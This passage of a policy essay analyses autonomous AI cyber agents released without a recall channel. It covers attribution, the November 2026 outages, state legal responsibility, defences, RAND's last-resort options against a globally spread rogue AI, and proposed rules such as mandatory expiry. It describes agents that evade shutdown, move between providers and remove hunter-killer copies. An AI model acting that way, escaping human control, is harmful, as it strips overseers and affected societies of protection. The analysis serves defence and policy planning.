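Attribution usually starts with technical traces, such as the attackers' code, the servers they rented, the language settings on their machines and the hours they worked. Attackers can forge these traces. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted code to make their attack look North Korean. Analysts noticed the forgery, and American prosecutors blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack in the same indictment that covered NotPetya.

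Governments can add secret intelligence from informants, intercepted messages or access to the attackers' computers. Motive helps narrow the list of suspects, but it is weak evidence because several states may want to harm the same rival.

An agent without a recall channel would weaken some of this evidence much more than the rest.

| Evidence | What the agent's independence would weaken | What would remain |
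|---|---|---|
| Communications | Nobody sends the agent orders after its release | Messages from when its makers tested and released it |
| Habits | The agent can work at any hour and write new code | Tools and choices that its makers built in |
| The AI model | Very little | A captured copy may reveal which model the makers started from |
| Money and computers | An agent that earns its own money needs no further payments | Records of who paid for the first servers |
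| Secret intelligence | No operators discuss the attack from day to day | The people who built the agent and approved its release |
| Motive | The agent's targets may drift away from its sponsor's interests | The first targets |

Most of the remaining evidence dates from before the release or soon after it. Investigators therefore need to find the first machines the agent entered, and the owners of those machines need to have kept their records. Identifying the model may not help much if it is open-weight, because anyone could have downloaded it.

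Attribution needs to be fast as well as accurate. In the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, it emerged as key to shaping the international response. According to RAND's full report, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in game time, and the motive was still unknown. The designers chose that delay, so it is not an estimate of how long a real investigation would take. But a president might have to make decisions during such a week.

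### The outages of November 2026

Investigators also have to establish whether an attack happened. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), several large banks, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the NSA. Many people suspected a cyberattack, but the available evidence suggests that ordinary faults were the cause.

Microsoft (2026) traced its outage to a hidden defect in Windows that took effect when planned maintenance coincided with a traffic shift and peak demand. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) gives similarly mundane explanations for other outages. Workers at an FAA site in Arkansas were replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable when data flooded an older system, and the agency grounded all US flights for hours. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Apple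 blamed an internal update, and the NSA blamed routine maintenance. According to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the outages were separate and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack".

AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA and bank outages. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched security updates. AI models now find software flaws faster than staff can safely fix them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own employees on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

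The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees. His *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes* (2026) says the incidents were unrelated and don't seem to be the result of AI, except for the NSA's outage, which he thinks the public may never understand. His view fits the accounts from Microsoft and the FAA, neither of which mentions a rushed security fix. Rushed fixes are a better explanation for the banks' outages, and the banks reportedly gave Congress that explanation themselves. In early December, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* still said only that such fixes appeared to be the cause.

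Officials added to the confusion. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence (Lichtenberg, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, 2026). But he told reporters that he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack (Tangermann, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, 2026). Fortune also promoted the story under a headline that said bank accounts were "under attack from rogue AI".

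That week the FBI also warned that hackers were using autonomous AI tools against companies. Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026) presented the warning as a contradiction of the official account, but the two were consistent, because AI-assisted attacks in recent months don't show that any particular outage was an attack.

Public attention probably made the outages look more connected than they were, because people looking for a pattern saw each new fault as confirmation. Only a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported problems, and in another week those reports might have gone almost unnoticed.

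The same confusion could be dangerous between hostile states, because a government that already feared a rival's AI might treat a week like this as the start of an attack. A real agent could also hide among ordinary failures. Prompt, detailed fault reports would reduce both risks. Microsoft's report is dated eight days after its outage, which is quick for a complex failure but slow for a military crisis.

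### "The AI acted alone"

A government accused of releasing an agent might reply that nobody ordered the attack. This could be true of an attack on a particular target, such as a hospital the agent chose months later. But people built the agent, gave it a goal and decided to release it, and the law can judge those decisions.

Legal analysis usually starts with the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts accept many of them as statements of existing law. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act that is legally its own and breaches one of its obligations. The acts of its officials and soldiers count as its own, even when those people exceed their orders. So do the acts of private people who follow its instructions or work under its direction or control, and acts that it later adopts as its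 own.

The articles also cover a more formal version of the excuse, *force majeure*, which a state can plead if an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to meet an obligation. The plea isn't available to a state that caused the situation or accepted the risk, and a government that knowingly gave up the ability to recall the AI would have done both.

States also have duties concerning harm that comes from their territory. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Similarly, a government that knows a rogue AI is running in its data centres has to make reasonable efforts to stop the harm, although it doesn't have to succeed.

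These rules apply differently depending on how the agent got loose:

- **Deliberate release.** The decision to release the agent is the state's own act. The victim still has to show that it broke a rule, such as the ban on using force or on coercive interference in another state's internal affairs. Disrupting the count in a national election is a standard example of such interference.
- **Negligent loss.** The officials' carelessness also belongs to the state, but no general rule makes a state pay for every accident. The victim would probably have to show that the government failed to take reasonable precautions. Space law is stricter. A state must pay for damage that its satellites cause on the ground even if it was not at fault, and no similar treaty covers software.
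- **A proxy's agent.** In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not automatically responsible for all the abuses of the Contra rebels it had armed and trained in Nicaragua. It was responsible for arming and training them. By the same reasoning, a government that gave criminals an agent would have to answer for handing it over, even if it wasn't legally responsible for everything the agent did.

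Lawyers disagree about how much control a state must have over a proxy to be responsible for its actions. The court in the Nicaragua case required "effective control" of the particular operation, while the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted looser "overall control" of an organised armed group. Neither test suits an agent that even the proxy can't control. It may be easier to show that the proxy released the agent on the government's instructions.

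States also disagree about whether they have a binding duty to stop cyberattacks from their territory. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say they do. The United States, Britain and Israel have not accepted that such a rule exists for cyberspace. The disagreement matters most for sheltered systems and accidental losses, where the victim may have no other legal argument.

Another dispute is whether the agent's later choices count as the state's acts. If the law treats the agent like a soldier, everything it does may count, even if it disobeys, but if it is more like a drifting mine, only the human decisions to make and release it count. A state would be responsible for a deliberate release under either view, but the first would make a careless government responsible for much more. States also have not agreed on whether destroying data, without physical damage, can justify military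 self-defence.

The victim can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the responsible state meet its obligations. If the government can't recall the agent, it can't simply end the attack, but pressure could still make it share the agent's design, help remove copies and pay compensation. Being unable to recall the agent is therefore a weaker excuse politically as well as legally.

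### Limiting what the agent can do

Companies can try to keep capable models away from attackers by protecting the models' parameters from theft and checking who uses their most powerful systems. These measures do not stop a government that trains its own model. They delay criminals and less advanced states, but open-weight models soon catch up.

Hardening essential services means fixing software flaws and separating important systems from the public internet. AI can help find the flaws, but the November outages show that rushing the fixes can disrupt services. An official quoted by Tangermann said organisations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for". Small utilities and hospitals are likely to need the most help.

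Defenders can try to detect a hostile agent by watching for unusual activity, setting up decoy systems and sharing what they find. Sharing is especially useful against many copies of the same agent, because one victim's discovery may help the others. It is less useful if each copy changes its methods.

Cloud companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can cut off an agent's computers and money. This would work best against a large agent that needs expensive chips, and it could make a growing number of copies start to fall. The agent might move to providers that check their customers less carefully, so the defence depends on cooperation between countries.

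Manual backups protect people even if every other defence fails. Dubber and Lazar recommend investing in non-digital alternatives for critical infrastructure and researching ways to disable a rogue MAICA. In their election example, the agent learns that officials print the voter roll a week before the vote, so it wipes the records eight days before. If officials had also printed a copy a month earlier, they would have lost only the changes made since.

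### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer examines what the United States could do quickly, and without other countries' help, if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened the survival of the government or humanity, but none of the options looks reliable.

| Option | Intended effect | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics and power supply the AI needs | Widespread loss of electricity and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings may protect the computers |
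| Global internet shutdown | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate easily | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and industry | The AI may find other routes, and existing copies survive |
| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the AI's computing power | The programs also take over computers that people need | The AI may adapt faster or remove them |
| Hunter-killer AI | Another AI finds and removes the rogue copies | A second AI might escape control | Limits that keep it safe may make it too weak |

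The nuclear option is the least attractive. One explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A metal building without windows would weaken the pulse inside it tenfold. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack.

The internet has no single off switch either. The United States might have some influence over the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. Most lookups would probably fail after a day without those servers. But the directory exists mainly for people's convenience, and an AI could use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,500 exchange points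 and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites.

Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. A hunter-killer AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. A discouraging precedent is Welchia, a worm released in 2003 that removed another worm and tried to install the missing security update. Its traffic clogged the networks it was supposed to help.

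These options are meant for a global catastrophe, so most would be far too extreme to use against an agent disrupting one country. If defenders could locate the agent, cutting power to a particular data centre would do far less harm. Vermeer also argues that countries should plan together before a crisis, because local action in many places is more likely to work than a single drastic act by one government.

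### Rules for governments

Under proposed rules for HACCAs, dangerous operations would need a written risk assessment and then approval from senior officials. These rules could stop an overconfident agency from releasing an agent that its political leaders didn't understand. They wouldn't restrain a leader who wanted an uncontrolled release, but they would create a record of who approved it.

Governments could also agree to deploy only agents whose shutdown mechanism they had tested. Passing a test in an exercise would not be enough, because the mechanism has to work after the agent has spread and an enemy has tampered with it. Regularly shutting the agent down during real operations would provide better evidence and a chance to check what it was doing.

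A third proposal is to put civilian services and nuclear command systems off limits. UN members have already endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime. Nuclear systems are harder to protect this way, because an agent has to recognise them, and no government wants to give its rivals a list of the networks its nuclear forces use. A safer rule would keep autonomous agents out of all of a nuclear power's military networks, but intelligence agencies would be reluctant to accept it.

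Crisis hotlines require less trust between governments. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear risk communications link for serious cyber incidents too. Governments could agree in advance what information to share if they lost control of an AI agent, such as how to recognise its copies. A government that was still denying responsibility would not use the hotline, so hotlines would help more with accidents than with deliberate releases.

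The main objection to a ban is that nobody could verify it, because no state would let inspectors see its cyber weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

A ban could cover how governments use agents rather than what they possess. A 1907 international convention did this for sea mines, allowing unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. A similar rule could require every cyber agent to stop by a fixed date unless its operators renewed its orders. Enforcing it would not require inspecting laboratories. If investigators traced an agent to a government and it was still attacking without an operator after the longest permitted period, that government would have broken the rule, whatever it had intended.

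This doesn't remove the need for attribution, and it can't prevent the first violation, just as the rules on mines didn't stop states from breaking them in both world wars. But most governments would give up little by accepting the rule, because an agent that reliably expires is usually more useful to them than one that never stops.

### What would discourage a release?

The effect of better defences depends on which ones improve. The earlier worked example scored an attack as pB − sD − aR, the expected benefit minus the expected losses from blowback and retaliation. For a regime with little to lose from blowback, a recallable agent scored 19 and an uncontrolled one 25. The table changes only the chance of success (p) and the chance of attribution (a), again with invented numbers.

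| Change | Recallable agent | Uncontrolled agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 − 1 − 30 = 19 | 50 − 5 − 20 = 25 |
| Investigators get better at finding command channels (a = 0.8 and 0.4) | 50 − 1 − 40 = 9 | 50 − 5 − 20 = 25 |
| Investigators get better at finding makers and funders (a = 0.75 and 0.7) | 50 − 1 − 37.5 = 11.5 | 50 − 5 − 35 = 10 |
| Victims recover faster (p = 0.2) | 20 − 1 − 30 = −11 | 20 − 5 − 20 = −5 |
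| Better tracing of makers and funders, and faster recovery | 20 − 1 − 37.5 = −18.5 | 20 − 5 − 35 = −20 |

Better tracing could backfire if it only exposes command channels, because it would give a government more reason to release an agent without a command channel. Evidence about who built and paid for the agent has the opposite effect, since it would still exist without the channel. Accepting the excuse that the AI acted alone would also encourage governments to release uncontrolled agents, because they would be punished less for doing so but no less for directing an attack.

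Faster recovery makes both kinds of attack a poor choice in this example, but it isn't enough by itself. If the regime were certain that nobody would trace the uncontrolled agent, releasing it would score 15 even with a 20% chance of success.
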